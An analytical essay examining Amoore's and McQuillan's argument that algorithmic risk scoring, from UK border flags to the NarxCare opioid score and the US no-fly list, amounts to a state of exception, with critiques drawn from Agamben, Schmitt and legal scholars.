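# Algorithmic states of exception: Dan McQuillan, Louise Amoore and the claim that machine learning governs outside the law

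## What a state of exception is, and Louise Amoore's account of risk scores at the border

In a state of exception, a government suspends legal rules, usually in the name of necessity, and goes on using its power without them. Familiar forms are martial law, the state of siege and rule by emergency decree. The idea comes from constitutional theory, and most discussion of it goes back to the German jurist Carl Schmitt (1888–1985) and the Italian philosopher Giorgio Agamben. Since the attacks of 11 September 2001, some scholars have applied it to computer systems that score people for risk. Louise Amoore, a political geographer at Durham University, studied such systems at Britain's borders. Dan McQuillan, who writes on computing and society, later applied the idea to machine learning in general. Both hold that software can now produce something like an exception in small daily decisions, without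 anyone declaring an emergency.

### Schmitt and Agamben

Schmitt opened *Political Theology* (1922), which George Schwab translated into English, with the definition "Sovereign is he who decides on the exception." He argued that a legal rule presupposes a normal situation in which officials can apply it, and that no legislator can describe every emergency beforehand. At most, a constitution can name who may act in one. The sovereign is whoever decides that an emergency exists and what to do about it. An exception requires authority that is unlimited in principle and the suspension of the entire existing order, so an ordinary police emergency measure does not qualify. Schmitt expressly applied his definition to the borderline case, not to routine. After 1933 he sided with the Nazis and, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Carl Schmitt* recounts, defended Hitler's extrajudicial killings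 of political opponents.

In *State of Exception*, Agamben (2005) used the concept to criticize modern governments, including democracies. Governments have usually justified exceptional powers as necessary. When the parliament of neutral Switzerland gave its executive unlimited powers in 1914, some jurists argued that a law of necessity was inherent in the state's existence. Governments soon used economic trouble, as well as war, to justify such powers. In 1935 a French government issued more than five hundred decrees "having force of law" to protect the franc.

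Jurists use the phrase "force of law" for decrees that are not formally laws but bind people as laws do. Agamben argues that in a state of exception, law and its force separate completely. The statute stays valid but nobody applies it, while acts with no legal standing acquire its force. He calls this a force of law without law. He describes the sovereign's position as "to be outside and yet belong", because whoever suspends the legal order steps outside it but still claims authority from it.

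Agamben uses the term "bare life" for people subjected to the exception, meaning human beings stripped of legal and political standing, and his main example is the camp inmate. The legal basis for the Nazi camps was "protective custody", which let the police detain people who had committed no crime, solely to avert a danger to the state. Agamben saw something similar in the American military order of November 2001, which left the men at Guantánamo Bay neither prisoners of war nor accused persons. His broadest claim is that the exception has become normal. He thinks Western governments seldom declare it any more because they have made security an everyday technique of governing.

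### From travel data to a flag

If the exception no longer needs a declaration, it might occur almost anywhere, and Amoore looked for it in bookings and card payments. *Transactions after 9/11* (2008), which she wrote with Marieke de Goede, started from the official view that the attacks had succeeded partly because nobody had connected the available intelligence. Governments responded by mining and linking records of ordinary purchases and journeys. Amoore and de Goede argued that "another spatiality of exception" was emerging in this use of data, in which a person's past habits become grounds for freezing their assets, searching them or deporting them. In *Algorithmic war*, Amoore (2009) described the same techniques as bringing pre-emption into the most mundane spaces. Pre-emption means acting against something a person might do, without waiting for evidence that they have done it.

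Amoore (2011) gives the fullest account of the mechanism in *Data derivatives*. She drew on interviews from 2009 with software designers, consultants and officials, many of them involved in e-Borders, a British programme that gave people entering or leaving the country a risk score or flag. Airlines supplied two kinds of data. The first was a short record of name, passport number and flight details. The second, which the analysts' software worked on, was the passenger name record, which was created at booking and could hold up to 40 items.

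The software joined these scattered items using association rules, which are if-then rules that link data occurring together, whether or not one item causes another. One of Amoore's examples produces a risk flag and an instruction to detain if a traveller has previously stayed in Pakistan for more than three months and a third party has paid for their flight. Another picks out two people who bought their tickets on one credit card but are not sitting together, and prompts a set of questions. Amoore gives these as rules that a system may contain, not as e-Borders' actual code.

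The technique comes from commerce. A retailer who suspects that people who buy bread also buy butter can check the tills every evening, because both purchases are recorded there. The border rule ends in an instruction to staff, and terrorist attacks are so rare that there is almost nothing to check the rule against.

The rules come largely from conversation. Amoore's interviewees described a "rapid fire Q & A" between the designers and people from immigration, customs, counter-terrorism, the police and the front line. They asked each other what age range to set for a drug couriers' route, or whether a seating pattern should count for more when combined with a one-way ticket. One official described a customs officer who could scan pages of data and see that an odd-looking journey, with several legs, seaports and cash payment, was only a contract seaman going home. The official said the aim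 was to automate that kind of intuition.

The border guard sees none of this deliberation. A consultant told Amoore that because there were a thousand staff to direct, the complex offline analysis had to come back "in a decisive format". The guard therefore sees a coloured flag or a score, and responds by stopping the traveller, asking questions, searching a bag or calling the police. At an automated gate, the score opens or shuts the barrier without a guard.

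### The data derivative and the shifting norm

Amoore calls the finished flag or score a data derivative, by analogy with finance. A financial derivative lets a trader take a position on one attribute of an asset, such as swings in its price, without owning the asset. A risk flag is similarly separate from the bookings and payments behind it, so agencies can share it and act on it even when those records are long gone. The flag is also an inference about who a traveller might be and what they might intend, whereas the records show what the traveller did. Amoore wonders how anyone could reply to such an inference. Disputing an intention that nobody has stated is much harder than disputing a wrong passport number.

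Amoore repeatedly describes the derivative as indifferent to its underlying data. This seems too strong if taken literally, because a different method of payment may change the flag. But the flag leaves out the reason the traveller paid that way, and with it most of what would distinguish an innocent journey from a guilty one.

The idea implies that privacy rules limiting what data the state may collect do not limit what it infers from the rest. After a dispute over sending European passenger records to the United States, the number of data fields fell from 34 to 19, and Canada's privacy commissioner ruled that in-flight meal choices should be filtered out as "cultural indicators". Amoore argues that both measures missed the point, because the state could still derive risk scores from the remaining data. The systems' designers told her that they wanted to discard any item that did not help,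 which the UK Border Agency compared to throwing away the straw in a haystack.

Amoore did not compare scores before and after the cut, and she overstates her case in one respect, because a rule that uses meal choice cannot run without the meal-choice field. But a designer who loses that field may get much the same result from the route, the payer and the length of stay. Limits on individual fields cannot rule this out, which is enough to support her criticism of such limits.

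The system's standard of normality also changes. A census-style statistician establishes what is normal for a population and then looks for deviations, but in e-Borders what counted as normal depended on the route, the hour and the circumstances. The programme's deputy director told Amoore that an anomaly would be self-evident only "on this particular day, at this particular time". Amoore draws here on Michel Foucault, the French historian of power, who distinguished between making people conform to one model and plotting many different curves of normality. Travellers who raise no alarm help to shape these curves because their records, a European official explained to her, give an indication of how normal people travel. The record of an uneventful family holiday can therefore help make somebody else's trip look odd. Aradau and Blanke (2017), in *Governing others*, describe a related development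 in intelligence agencies, whose analysts search for the isolated dot, the sudden spike or the unusual node in a network. They single a person out as an anomaly in the data before that person is any recognisable kind of enemy.

### False alarms

One rule in Amoore's account flagged one-way tickets that a third party had paid for less than five days before travel. It produced clusters of false alarms on flights serving ski resorts, because insurance companies were flying injured skiers home. The designers then added the flight route to the rule so that it no longer flagged such tickets on those flights.

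Amoore concludes that a false alarm can never be an error in the system's own terms, because the designers use it to refine the rules and the norm. She is half right. The designers plainly did recognise that flagging the skiers was a mistake, or they would have had no reason to change anything. But the process doesn't treat the mistake as something done to a person. It uses the skier whom a guard pulled aside on a broken leg as data for a correction that benefits the next skier.

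How many people are in that position depends on arithmetic that holds for any search for something rare. Take an invented example. Ten million travellers cross a border, and 100 of them are real targets. The system is very good, far better than anyone could reasonably expect: it catches 99% of the targets and wrongly flags only 1% of everyone else. It therefore flags 99 targets. It also flags 1% of the other 9,999,900 travellers, which is 99,999 people. The chance that a flagged traveller is a real target is

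99 ÷ (99 + 99,999) ≈ 0.001,

or roughly one in 1,000. A guard who treated all of the roughly 100,100 flagged people as terrorists would be wrong about 999 times out of 1,000.

The flag still raises the chance that a person is a real target a hundredfold, from one in 100,000 to one in 1,000. That might justify two extra questions at the desk, but a night in a cell would be very hard to defend, and Amoore's Pakistan rule ends in detention. For even half the flags to be correct, the designers would have to cut the false-alarm rate from 1% to about 0.001%. They can lower it somewhat by raising the decision threshold, the score above which the system treats a person as a risk, but then the system will miss more real targets.

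The system in the example also learns more from its false alarms than from its misses. The 99,999 false alarms help refine the rules, since a guard soon finds out that the skier is a skier, but the one missed target provides no information unless there is an attack. Weak rules are also not always the problem. Amoore mentions the failed bombing of a transatlantic flight on 25 December 2009, which was blamed on a failure to connect pieces of passenger data, although the suspect's name was already on a watchlist.

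### Who decides when a guard follows a score?

Amoore's material fits the idea of an exception less easily than the phrase from 2008 suggests. In 2011 she took up the philosopher Jacques Derrida's argument that someone who merely applies a rule has not decided anything, because a real decision has to go beyond what the decider already knows. A guard who reads a flag and does what it prescribes is in that position, and Amoore writes that in one sense no decision takes place at the border.

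But Schmitt's exception consists of a decision, so without someone who decides there is no sovereign and no exception. He contrasted the exception with a mechanism "that has become torpid by repetition", which describes a thousand guards reading flags off their screens reasonably well. In his terms, the scored border looks much more like the rule than the exception.

Amoore looks for the decision earlier, and writes that it "does haunt the room" where people build the system and settle what one item should imply alongside another and how intrusive a response each combination warrants. Amoore (2014), in *Security and the incalculable*, argues more generally that decisions based on rules and risk are always political already, because they arrange possible combinations and the arrangement has effects in the world. Her best evidence is from July 2005, when London was bombed while IBM was running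 Project Semaphore, the pilot for e-Borders. The prime minister, Tony Blair, asked for the pilot to be extended to flights between Pakistan and London, and British citizens of Pakistani origin became new persons of interest in the rules. Blair had responded to an emergency by changing whom the state would look at, and the software then applied the change to one passenger after another.

This is the closest her examples come to Schmitt, but Blair widened a screening programme, which did not amount to suspending the legal order. The people debating the age of drug couriers had even less power. They worked under contract to a government that could dismiss them, as it dismissed Raytheon, the programme's first lead contractor, over delays.

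Agamben's version of the concept suits Amoore's account better because it does not require a formal declaration. He is interested in acts that bind people without a law behind them, which might describe a search that follows from a flag. But someone who makes this argument has to show that no law supports the search. Amoore's interviews are about how designers build rules, and they contain very little about the legal powers under which a guard stops anyone.

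Amoore asks critics to recover the hunches and prejudices that went into the rules, which the finished product conceals, and to ask how else they might have been arranged. She explicitly disclaims any project of restoring proper human judgement, so she is not arguing for handing the decision back to the guard's conscience. In *The Politics of Possibility*, Amoore (2013) set this work within a broader change since 2001 in the attention that governments pay to events of low probability and high consequence. The book's first chapter reuses sections of *Algorithmic war*, and its second is a version of *Data derivatives*. The book also widens the range of people who might be involved. In Amoore's account, someone who designed risk algorithms to catch cheating in casinos or insurance can become a resource for homeland security.

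### What machine learning changes

All of this assumes that there are people who can explain why they wrote a rule. In *Securing with algorithms*, Amoore and Raley (2017) argue that this is less and less the case. The data-mining tools available in 2001 mostly found patterns in past transactions, which analysts could turn into rules for detecting future events. Machine-learning systems work through far larger and messier collections of text, images and video, and they find and apply new rules as they go. They derive both the criteria for a threat and the list of suspects from the data, so nobody has to define a threat in advance. A security analyst can see whom the system has flagged but "cannot meaningfully access" how it did so.

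This is a serious change for Amoore's earlier method. In 2009 she could ask an official about the drug couriers' route and learn that colleagues had argued over an age range. A learned model may use age in a way that no one chose or can put into words. People still make choices, however. Amoore and Raley list several: which data to train on, which algorithm to pick from a family of similar ones, where to set the sensitivity threshold, and how to verify the model before using it. They regard the resulting security decision as the work of a composite of people and software in which no single observer can be identified.

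This is also why they distrust the usual remedy of keeping a "human in the loop", a person who reviews what the machine proposes. The remedy assumes that someone can judge the system independently, and they doubt that such an independent individual was ever much more than a flattering self-image of the wealthy and powerful. The thousand guards give some support to this doubt, since a reviewer who sees only a flag has little basis for judging it.

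Their alternative is less satisfying on responsibility. They ask who answers for these systems' errors, but the idea of a composite agent makes that question harder to answer. A traveller whom a guard has wrongly detained cannot complain to a composite of people and software. Somebody is usually responsible for the threshold, though. In the invented example, somebody accepted a false-alarm rate of 1%, which meant flagging 99,999 harmless people, and they would be responsible for that choice whether a team had written the rules by hand or a model had learned them.

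## Dan McQuillan's argument that machine learning creates states of exception

Dan McQuillan, who teaches social computing at Goldsmiths, University of London, started from databases and online advertising rather than the border, where Amoore began, and his claim is broader than hers. In *Algorithmic States of Exception*, McQuillan (2015) argued that data-mining by companies and governments was beginning to create states of exception in ordinary life. He took the idea directly from Agamben and did not cite Amoore. He thought Edward Snowden's leaks about American and British intelligence agencies had distracted people from the businesses that track their users just as thoroughly to sell advertising.

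### From a database to a penalty

McQuillan begins with how organisations store data. A traditional relational database keeps it in tables with fields chosen in advance, so the designer has to anticipate most of the questions anyone will ask. Newer systems, known as NoSQL, drop the fixed tables. They hold whatever an organisation has on a person in one document, whose contents can change at any time, and analysts can ask questions that nobody foresaw. McQuillan's example is searching users' profile photos by eye colour.

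Data-mining software then looks for patterns in this material. Like the border rules, it finds correlations rather than causes. Some of its predictions will be wrong, and often nobody can explain in ordinary terms why it picked out a particular person.

McQuillan's argument becomes political when it turns to pre-emption, in which an organisation acts on a prediction. His examples include the US no-fly list and a Chicago police list of people thought likely to be involved in a shooting. He expected pre-emption to spread through "algorithmic regulation", an idea promoted by the technology publisher Tim O'Reilly. Under this approach, governments would manage social problems with the kind of statistical feedback that Google and Facebook use against spam.

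McQuillan thinks such algorithmic decisions have what Agamben calls the force of law without law. For example, a payday lender turns someone down after its software has combed through thousands of data points, including Facebook activity. Facebook closes an account because the user has crossed "some statistical confidence limit", and the user has nobody to appeal to. The systems belong to ordinary organisations, but McQuillan thinks their effects fall outside the law's reach, so he describes them with Agamben's phrase about being outside and yet belonging. He predicted "continuous partial states of exception".

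The database step in McQuillan's argument matters less than he suggests. Flexible storage makes this kind of work faster and broader in scope, but the border rules Amoore described worked with ordinary booking records.

The Facebook example fits Agamben's theory poorly, because in that theory a public authority suspends its own legal order. Facebook suspends no law when it closes an account. It relies on its terms of service, which are a contract, and it cannot detain the person it has shut out. McQuillan might answer that a state of exception dissolves the distinction between public and private, and he does call Facebook a "pseudo-public space". He also offers social media only as a prototype of what is coming. Still, a campaigner who loses an important political channel without explanation has a strong complaint about private power, and can make it without claiming that the law has been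 suspended.

His remark about parole weakens the argument more. University researchers had developed software that used a dataset of 60,000 crimes and dozens of variables to predict which people on parole or probation would commit murder or other crimes, and so how much supervision they should have. McQuillan thought the software might discriminate, but he granted that officials used it "within a legal context". He then turned to the "disposition matrix", the Obama administration's database of terrorism suspects, which he linked to the rise in drone strikes.

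The drone strikes are exceptional because the government decided to kill suspects without trial. Both systems predict who is dangerous, so prediction can't explain the difference, and the strikes would be just as exceptional if officials compiled the list of names by hand. On this evidence, machine learning supplies names for an exception that a government has already made. That use is worrying, but it supports a smaller claim than the one in the article.

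### Why he calls data protection futile

McQuillan accepts that privacy rights and data protection rules may be useful as a tactic, but calls them "futile as a strategy" for two reasons. First, predictive algorithms hide the act of inference. Due process requires somebody to weigh the evidence openly, which he thinks is impossible in principle when the judgment comes from a set of statistical patterns. Second, and more fundamentally in his view, a state of exception is a space without law. Legal distinctions stop working there, especially the one between public and private, on which data protection depends.

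The first reason, opacity, makes a decision hard to appeal but does not make it lawless. An English jury gives no reasons for its verdict, and the verdict is still lawful. The military order behind the detentions at Guantánamo Bay was a public document, so a decision can also be exceptional without being obscure. A court can still forbid the use of an obscure model.

The second reason assumes what McQuillan has to prove, which is that predictive systems create a space without law. If they do, it follows that the law cannot regulate them.

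Four years later, in *Non-Fascist AI*, McQuillan (2019) described the problem somewhat differently. He wrote that everyday algorithms "will not create a state of emergency per se" but would continuously adjust people's life chances. He also objected that anti-discrimination law assumes a level playing field and so hides the "perfectly legal injustices" that algorithms will amplify. But a legal injustice does not lie outside the law. It may be harder to fight because no court will stop it, and the obvious remedy is to change the law. McQuillan also kept the older language, warning that a far-right government could exploit the legal gaps that AI creates. That prediction is easier to defend because it does not require the law to have disappeared already.

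### Heretics, hackers and food riots

If law cannot help, resistance has to come from outside it. McQuillan, like Agamben, draws on the German critic Walter Benjamin, who argued that all violence used as a means either makes law or preserves it. Revolutionaries use violence to found a new legal order, the state uses it to defend the existing one, and the cycle continues. Benjamin's "pure means" is action that breaks this cycle because it neither makes law nor preserves it.

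McQuillan makes this rather abstract idea more concrete by pairing historical movements with modern ones. The Brethren of the Free Spirit, heretics of the thirteenth and fourteenth centuries, believed that direct experience of God had freed them from obedience to the Church. He likens them to Anonymous, the loose online movement that grew out of the 4chan image board, and to its offshoot LulzSec, which broke into the databases of security firms and state agencies and published what it found.

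McQuillan's other pair is the English food riots of the eighteenth century and Cryptoparties, gatherings that began in 2012 at which people teach each other to encrypt their messages. The historian E. P. Thompson found that the rioters were mainly setting a price, not looting. They seized grain, sold it at a price people could afford and generally gave the money to the owner. A sheriff in Gloucestershire reported in 1766 that they "pilfered very little". The activist Smári McCarthy hoped that easier encryption would raise the cost of mass surveillance from 13 cents per person per day to $10,000, and McQuillan counts this as setting a price too.

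The second pair is more persuasive, because encryption can make bulk surveillance more expensive. LulzSec's method risked exposing anyone in the databases. The FBI also ran sting operations against Anonymous, so the authorities could evidently still use the law when they wanted to. Neither tactic does much for people whose scores come from records they cannot encrypt or withhold, such as airline bookings and prescriptions.

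### Austerity and the virtual camp

In *Deep Learning and Human Disposability*, adapted from his book *Resisting AI*, McQuillan (2022) explains why governments would want these systems. After the financial crash of 2008, British public services faced more need with less money. Software that ranks people helps officials separate "deserving" from "undeserving" claimants, which McQuillan calls rationing. Machine learning sorts cases by fitting a decision boundary, a line between categories, and in welfare that line can determine who gets help.

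The partial exception, which the 2015 article mentions in passing, is central here. A person loses a service by falling on the wrong side of a boundary, perhaps without knowing it, while everyone else's rights do not change. Airbnb's patent describes software that scores guests for traits such as conscientiousness and Machiavellianism, and also considers their associates. The company has banned users with excellent reviews, citing "security reasons". It apparently did so because of who they knew, though it will not confirm this.

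McQuillan expects the exclusions to become harsher and securitization to justify them. Securitization means presenting something as a threat to survival so that the public accepts measures it would otherwise reject. He thinks officials and companies will treat people with bad scores as a danger to society or to the platform, and will not address the causes of poverty. He expects this process to end in a "virtual camp". For Agamben, the camp is the physical place where the state of exception becomes permanent. McQuillan fears that software will reproduce it as "an ever-present feature in the flow of algorithmic decision-making".

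McQuillan's argument goes far beyond his examples. A guest whom Airbnb turns away can still book a hotel, hire a lawyer and vote, and so is not reduced to bare life. Exclusions could accumulate without a declared emergency if one organisation's score fed into another's, but McQuillan does not describe anyone to whom this has happened. His clearest cases of a full exception are refugee camps such as Moria in Greece, and he does not suggest that machine learning created them.

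### NarxCare

A better test is NarxCare, an American system for scoring patients who receive opioids and other controlled drugs. According to *A call for better validation of opioid overdose risk algorithms*, federal agencies encouraged states to set up databases of these prescriptions as the opioid crisis grew. The United States had 106,699 drug overdose deaths in 2021, most of them involving an opioid. NarxCare, sold by Bamboo Health, turns the state records into several scores, including an Overdose Risk Score from 000 to 999. Clinicians may see the scores next to a patient's height, according to Drug Policy Facts' *Clinical Decision Support Tools and Pain Management*.

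McQuillan describes NarxCare as an opaque machine-learning system that searches medical and other records. Vets often prescribe opioids for sick dogs in the owner's name, and he reports that the software counted these drugs against the owners. Doctors and hospitals then denied painkillers to people with serious conditions such as endometriosis. He adds that the system used past sexual abuse to predict addiction. He also reports that many states force doctors and pharmacists to consult such databases by threatening them with professional sanctions.

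Bamboo Health released technical documentation in September 2023, and Wang, Stofer and colleagues (2026) used it to try to rebuild the score in *Algorithmic opacity in opioid risk scoring and the need for transparent AI regulation*. The score comes from logistic regression, a simple statistical technique that multiplies each input by a fixed weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability. The inputs include the number of prescribers and the dose of opioids over set periods. The developers found the weights by comparing more than 5,000 people who had died of accidental overdoses in one Midwestern state with 500,000 patients who had not.

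McQuillan's best case therefore does not depend on a neural network or a NoSQL database. It was opaque largely because of commercial secrecy, which a legislature could abolish, so it does not support his view that open judgement is impossible in principle.

McQuillan's claim about sexual abuse is disputed. Bamboo Health denies in its *NarxCare® Frequently Asked Questions* that NarxCare has ever contained sexual assault histories, criminal histories, medical claims or electronic health records. This denial is hard to reconcile with DC Health's *NarxCare Product Sheet* (2019), which advertised risk scores whose data "may include" medical claims, health records and criminal justice data. The wording describes an option and does not prove that any state used it. The list also does not mention sexual abuse, so McQuillan's specific claim remains unproven.

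The evidence on accuracy is mixed. Wang and colleagues rebuilt the NarxCare model using California's prescription records and a national database of insurance claims. They measured precision, the share of flagged patients who really had the predicted outcome. The company had reported 0.75, but the rebuilt models scored between 0.01 and 0.32, so even the best was wrong about roughly two in three flagged patients. Only about 1% of patients in the California data had the outcome, so flagging people at random would also have scored 0.01. The comparison is loose, however, because the rebuilt models predicted addiction treatment or opioid-related diagnoses, whereas the original was trained on overdose deaths. Wang and colleagues explicitly do not claim that NarxCare's scores are wrong.

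However, Bamboo Health (2021) publicised a federally funded study of nearly 1,500 patients in Ohio and Indiana. Anson reports in *Petition Asks FDA to Take NarxCare Off the Market* that the study found the scores a "useful initial screening tool", 86.5% accurate in identifying patients at low risk. This is reassuring for patients with low scores, but it provides much less information about patients with high scores, who are the most likely to go without painkillers.

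In 2023 a non-profit, the Center for U.S. Policy, petitioned the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to declare NarxCare a misbranded medical device and take it off the market. The group complained that providers kept turning away patients in acute pain, Axios reported in *FDA weighs when software becomes a medical device* (2023). The FDA rejected the petition that July on procedural grounds, although Inside Health Policy reported that the agency would investigate the matter. More than 20 states and five of the six major pharmacy retailers still use the software. Wang and colleagues describe a regulatory gap in which NarxCare has avoided review before sale, even though FDA guidance treats software that produces a risk score for a disease as a device.

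A great deal of law surrounds NarxCare. States run the databases, medical boards take complaints, and patients can ask for a copy of their records and have errors corrected. None of this may help the dog's owner, who might find no error to correct because the pharmacy did dispense the drug. Bamboo Health tells clinicians never to refuse medication because of the score alone, but a doctor who fears for their licence may treat a high score as an order to refuse. Even if the doctor prescribes the drug, a pharmacist can refuse to dispense it.

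The NarxCare score is as close as McQuillan comes to Agamben's force of law without law. The score is not a legal command, but some patients seem to lose their medicine as if it were. However, its force comes from legal duties and professionals' fear of breaking them, so the law has not been suspended. The philosophical paper *Automated opioid risk scores* instead treats NarxCare as a case of epistemic injustice, the wrong of denying someone proper credit as a person who knows things. That seems to describe more exactly what happens when a doctor believes a score over a patient's own account of their pain.

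### Reviewers and the people's councils

Stürmer and Carrigan, who reviewed *Resisting AI* in 2023, admired its explanations of machine learning but found too little technical analysis behind its claims about society. They thought the link between AI and fascism was tenuous and much of the argument familiar from older criticism of bureaucracy. NarxCare partly supports their view, since it is a regression with ten inputs and is more like a clerk's points table than deep learning. McQuillan might not mind, because he calls AI "an upgrade to the existing bureaucratic order" in the book. But a bureaucracy, like Amoore's scored border, looks more like the rule in Schmitt's sense than the exception.

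Cabello Fernández-Delgado (2024), in *Dan McQuillan, Resisting AI*, is much more favourable, and quotes the warning about the virtual camp as describing a danger that has already arrived. He disagrees with McQuillan about the General Data Protection Regulation, the European Union's main privacy law. When he wrote, Meta had not launched Threads in the EU, and he thought this was largely because it feared lawsuits by the campaign group noyb. Delaying an app does not give anyone a proper answer about their score, but if he is right, data protection law could still hold back one of the world's largest companies, which is hard to reconcile with the word "futile".

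After 2015, McQuillan changed his remedy from hackers to people's councils, assemblies that reach decisions by consensus, give marginalised people a central role and ask who defined the problem that a model is supposed to solve. One of his precedents is the Lucas Plan of 1976, in which shop stewards at the British firm Lucas Aerospace proposed that it make wind turbines and electric cars. Management rejected the plan. George (2024), in *Dan McQuillan, Resisting AI*, recounts that McQuillan's book also draws on the revolution in Rojava and on the Luddites.

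Nathan Schneider, in his review of *Resisting AI*, called the recent record of such assemblies "tragically meager". He pointed out that the nearest thing to a major victory over corporate AI was the Writers Guild of America strike, which was won by an old-fashioned trade union. He also suspected that many readers would not recognise their own experience of chatbots in the book.

McQuillan has since defended the councils in *Resisting the Techno-Fascist Takeover*, without naming his reviewers. He wrote that the proposal "still holds" and that councils could grow out of union branches, parent-teacher associations or activist groups. Including union branches partly answers Schneider's point, but McQuillan gives no example of a council that has stopped an AI system. He also dismisses appeals to the authorities to follow their own rules as fruitless. Yet a patients' council that wanted pharmacists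 to ignore a score would need some power over pharmacists, and the obvious source of that power is the law.

### From the exception to decomputing

After the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, McQuillan turned to generative AI. He called ChatGPT a "bullshit generator" in *We come to bury ChatGPT, not to praise it*. HOLO's *It’s Not Time to Chat with AI, But to Resist it* (2023) quotes him arguing in the same period that AI's social benefits were "still speculative". That judgement has dated badly, but his argument about exclusion never depended on it, because a highly capable system can still exclude people.

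His main idea since then has been "decomputing". In June 2024 he described it as "a logic for resisting datacentres", according to HOLO's *Dan McQuillan Considers the (Terrible) Ecology of AI* (2024). He later defined it as a combination of degrowth, which rejects the pursuit of endless economic growth, and a critical politics of technology. AI depends on enormous amounts of data, computing and electricity, so he wants local assemblies to oppose new data centres and to ask how any tool affects relations between people. In a talk announced by Western University (2026), he presented AI as the technology of an "interregnum", a period in which those in power try to keep control as conditions change.

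McQuillan now seems to rely much less on the idea of a state of exception. The phrase does not appear in his essay on the techno-fascist takeover or in the abstract of *AI, Decomputing and the Interregnum* (2026), where he refers instead to a gap between claims to legitimacy and "the actuality of destructive violence".

Its absence from the essay is surprising, because the essay is about the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), which the second Trump administration set up to cut federal spending. McQuillan says DOGE staff got into government personnel and payment systems and pooled data that agencies had kept apart to prevent abuses of power, and that court orders seemed unable to undo this. The staff also used a language model to help review 76,000 contracts at the Department of Veterans Affairs within 30 days, and told it to label those suitable for cancellation "munchable". An executive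 that carries on regardless of the courts is far closer to Agamben's subject than a closed Facebook account is. McQuillan explains the episode with a hacking term, "privilege escalation", and the escalation depended on officials obeying an order to hand over access.

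## Is the law really suspended? Objections and cases

The claim that algorithmic decisions fall outside the law can mean three things. The strongest version is that no rule covers what the official does, so the official cannot break one. Another version is that a rule exists, but the people it should protect cannot invoke it because the evidence, the criteria or the decision itself is secret or unintelligible. The weakest version is that the law is permissive, because a legislature or court has given officials wide discretion or exempted them from rules that bind others.

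Only the absence of law clearly fits Agamben's state of exception. The remedies also differ, since someone who cannot use the law needs disclosure and a hearing, while permissive law has to be changed or struck down.

### What the critics say

Agamben built his theory from Schmitt and Foucault, who disagreed about what power is. Schmitt's sovereign stands above society and commands it. Foucault held that power has no centre and runs through all social relations. It works mostly by encouraging normal behaviour, and it always meets some resistance. Deleixhe (2017), in *Biopolitical Sovereignty and Borderlands*, argues that one power cannot fit both descriptions, since it would have to be both centralized and dispersed, and both spectacular and hidden. Combining them gives Agamben a ruler who is all-powerful and everywhere, which makes resistance look hopeless.

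Deleixhe would keep Foucault's and Schmitt's theories apart when studying borders. Databases that quietly filter visa applicants fit Foucault's, while the militarized fences at Ceuta and Melilla fit Schmitt's. Amoore's border scores belong with the databases. Deleixhe accepts that Europe has had both kinds of border since the Syrian refugee crisis, but denies that they reinforce each other. His denial is hard to maintain for an individual traveller, because a flag in a database can lead to detention, though it doesn't follow that whoever wrote the flag is a sovereign.

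In *The exemplary exception*, Norris objects to Agamben's method. Agamben treats the camp as the model for Western politics and holds that an example has the same logical structure as an exception. He also accepts Schmitt's view that a sovereign decides on exceptions without being bound by any rule. Norris concludes that Agamben's choice of the camp is itself such a decision, which readers can only accept or reject. Anyone who likens a risk score to a camp therefore needs evidence from outside the theory, though the objection doesn't prove the comparison wrong.

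Jef Huysmans, who studies the politics of security, worries more that the word "exception" reduces politics to a sovereign confronting bare life, leaving little room for the organizations, class interests and legal disputes through which people ordinarily contest power. McQuillan partly addresses this by proposing people's councils, but not when he dismisses appeals to the authorities. The American Civil Liberties Union, the kind of organization Huysmans thinks the theory overlooks, supplied many of the lawyers in one of the main challenges to the no-fly list.

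In *Guantánamo Bay and the Annihilation of the Exception*, Fleur Johns (2005) disputes Agamben's best modern example, arguing that the detention camp is a product of intense legal classification. She thinks the exception is in retreat there, because the camp's procedures also help officials avoid the experience of deciding on one. Her argument is about how officials make decisions, and it doesn't imply that the detainees are any better off.

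The legal philosopher David Dyzenhaus explains how extensive law can still provide little protection. He distinguishes a legal "black hole", where the state acts without legal constraint, from a "grey hole", where people have some procedural rights but too few to contest the government's case effectively. He considers grey holes worse because they make uncontrolled power look lawful. Adrian Vermeule, in *Our Schmittian Administrative Law* (2009), argues that American administrative law inevitably contains both and that hoping to eliminate them is utopian.

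Dyzenhaus is more hopeful, and he points to British law on detention. A judge's dissent during the First World War led to clearer legislation before the Second, and a dissent during the Second helped lead to a tribunal that can examine secret evidence. A security-cleared advocate can challenge the government's case there, but cannot speak to the detained person after seeing the secret material. These changes took about eighty years, so Vermeule could cite the same history in support of his own view.

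Liam Stockdale offers the theorists a reply in E-IR's *Catastrophic Futures, Precarious Presents & Temporal Politics of (In)security*. Stockdale argues that an official acting pre-emptively has to imagine the future attack, and so helps to create the grounds for the decision. The suspect cannot prove that they would never have carried out the attack. Stockdale concludes that pre-emption by its nature enlarges official discretion and suspends the legal order "almost by default".

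The first half of that conclusion is convincing, but one of his own examples counts against the second. Canadian police arrested Mohamed Hersi at Toronto's airport in 2011 because they believed he was going to join the militant group Al-Shabaab, though they admitted he posed no direct threat to Canadians. But prosecutors charged him under a statute, and a court convicted him and sentenced him to ten years in prison. The law may be too harsh, but it was plainly applied. Stockdale's other main example, the American drone strike that killed Anwar al-Awlaki in 2011, is far closer to an exception. The Justice Department argued that deliberations inside the executive could satisfy a citizen's right to due process.

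Stockdale mentions in a note that other scholars use "counter law" for legislation that writes departures from ordinary legal standards into the law itself. Such law is permissive, and the term describes much pre-emption better than "exception" does. Aanonsen's *The technopolitics of cybersecurity* (2025) similarly draws on Olaf Corry's idea of "riskification", treating a political problem as a risk to be managed. Unlike securitization, riskification does not require a state of emergency.

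### The no-fly list

McQuillan used the American no-fly list as an example of pre-emption, and three lawsuits show how the list worked. Rahinah Ibrahim, a Malaysian doctoral student at Stanford, went to San Francisco airport in January 2005 to fly to a conference. She was recovering from surgery and had asked for a wheelchair. Police handcuffed her and held her for about two hours because she was on the list.

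A human error, not an algorithm, put Ibrahim on the No Fly List. The US District Court for the Northern District of California found in *Ibrahim v. Department of Homeland Security* (2014) that an FBI agent had filled in a nomination form in exactly the opposite way from its instructions. He had meant to put her on other watchlists. He learned of his mistake eight years later, when her lawyers questioned him under oath.

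Officials took her off the no-fly list almost immediately, but the State Department revoked her visa that same month. One official there had complained that a stack of pending revocations, including hers, contained "virtually no derogatory information". The department had no practical way to find out why the FBI was interested in each person, so it treated the existence of an investigation as sufficient. Another official described the approach as "revoke first and resolve the issues later". The case is a clear example of Amoore's argument that a risk flag can circulate without the facts behind it, although this flag came from a paper form.

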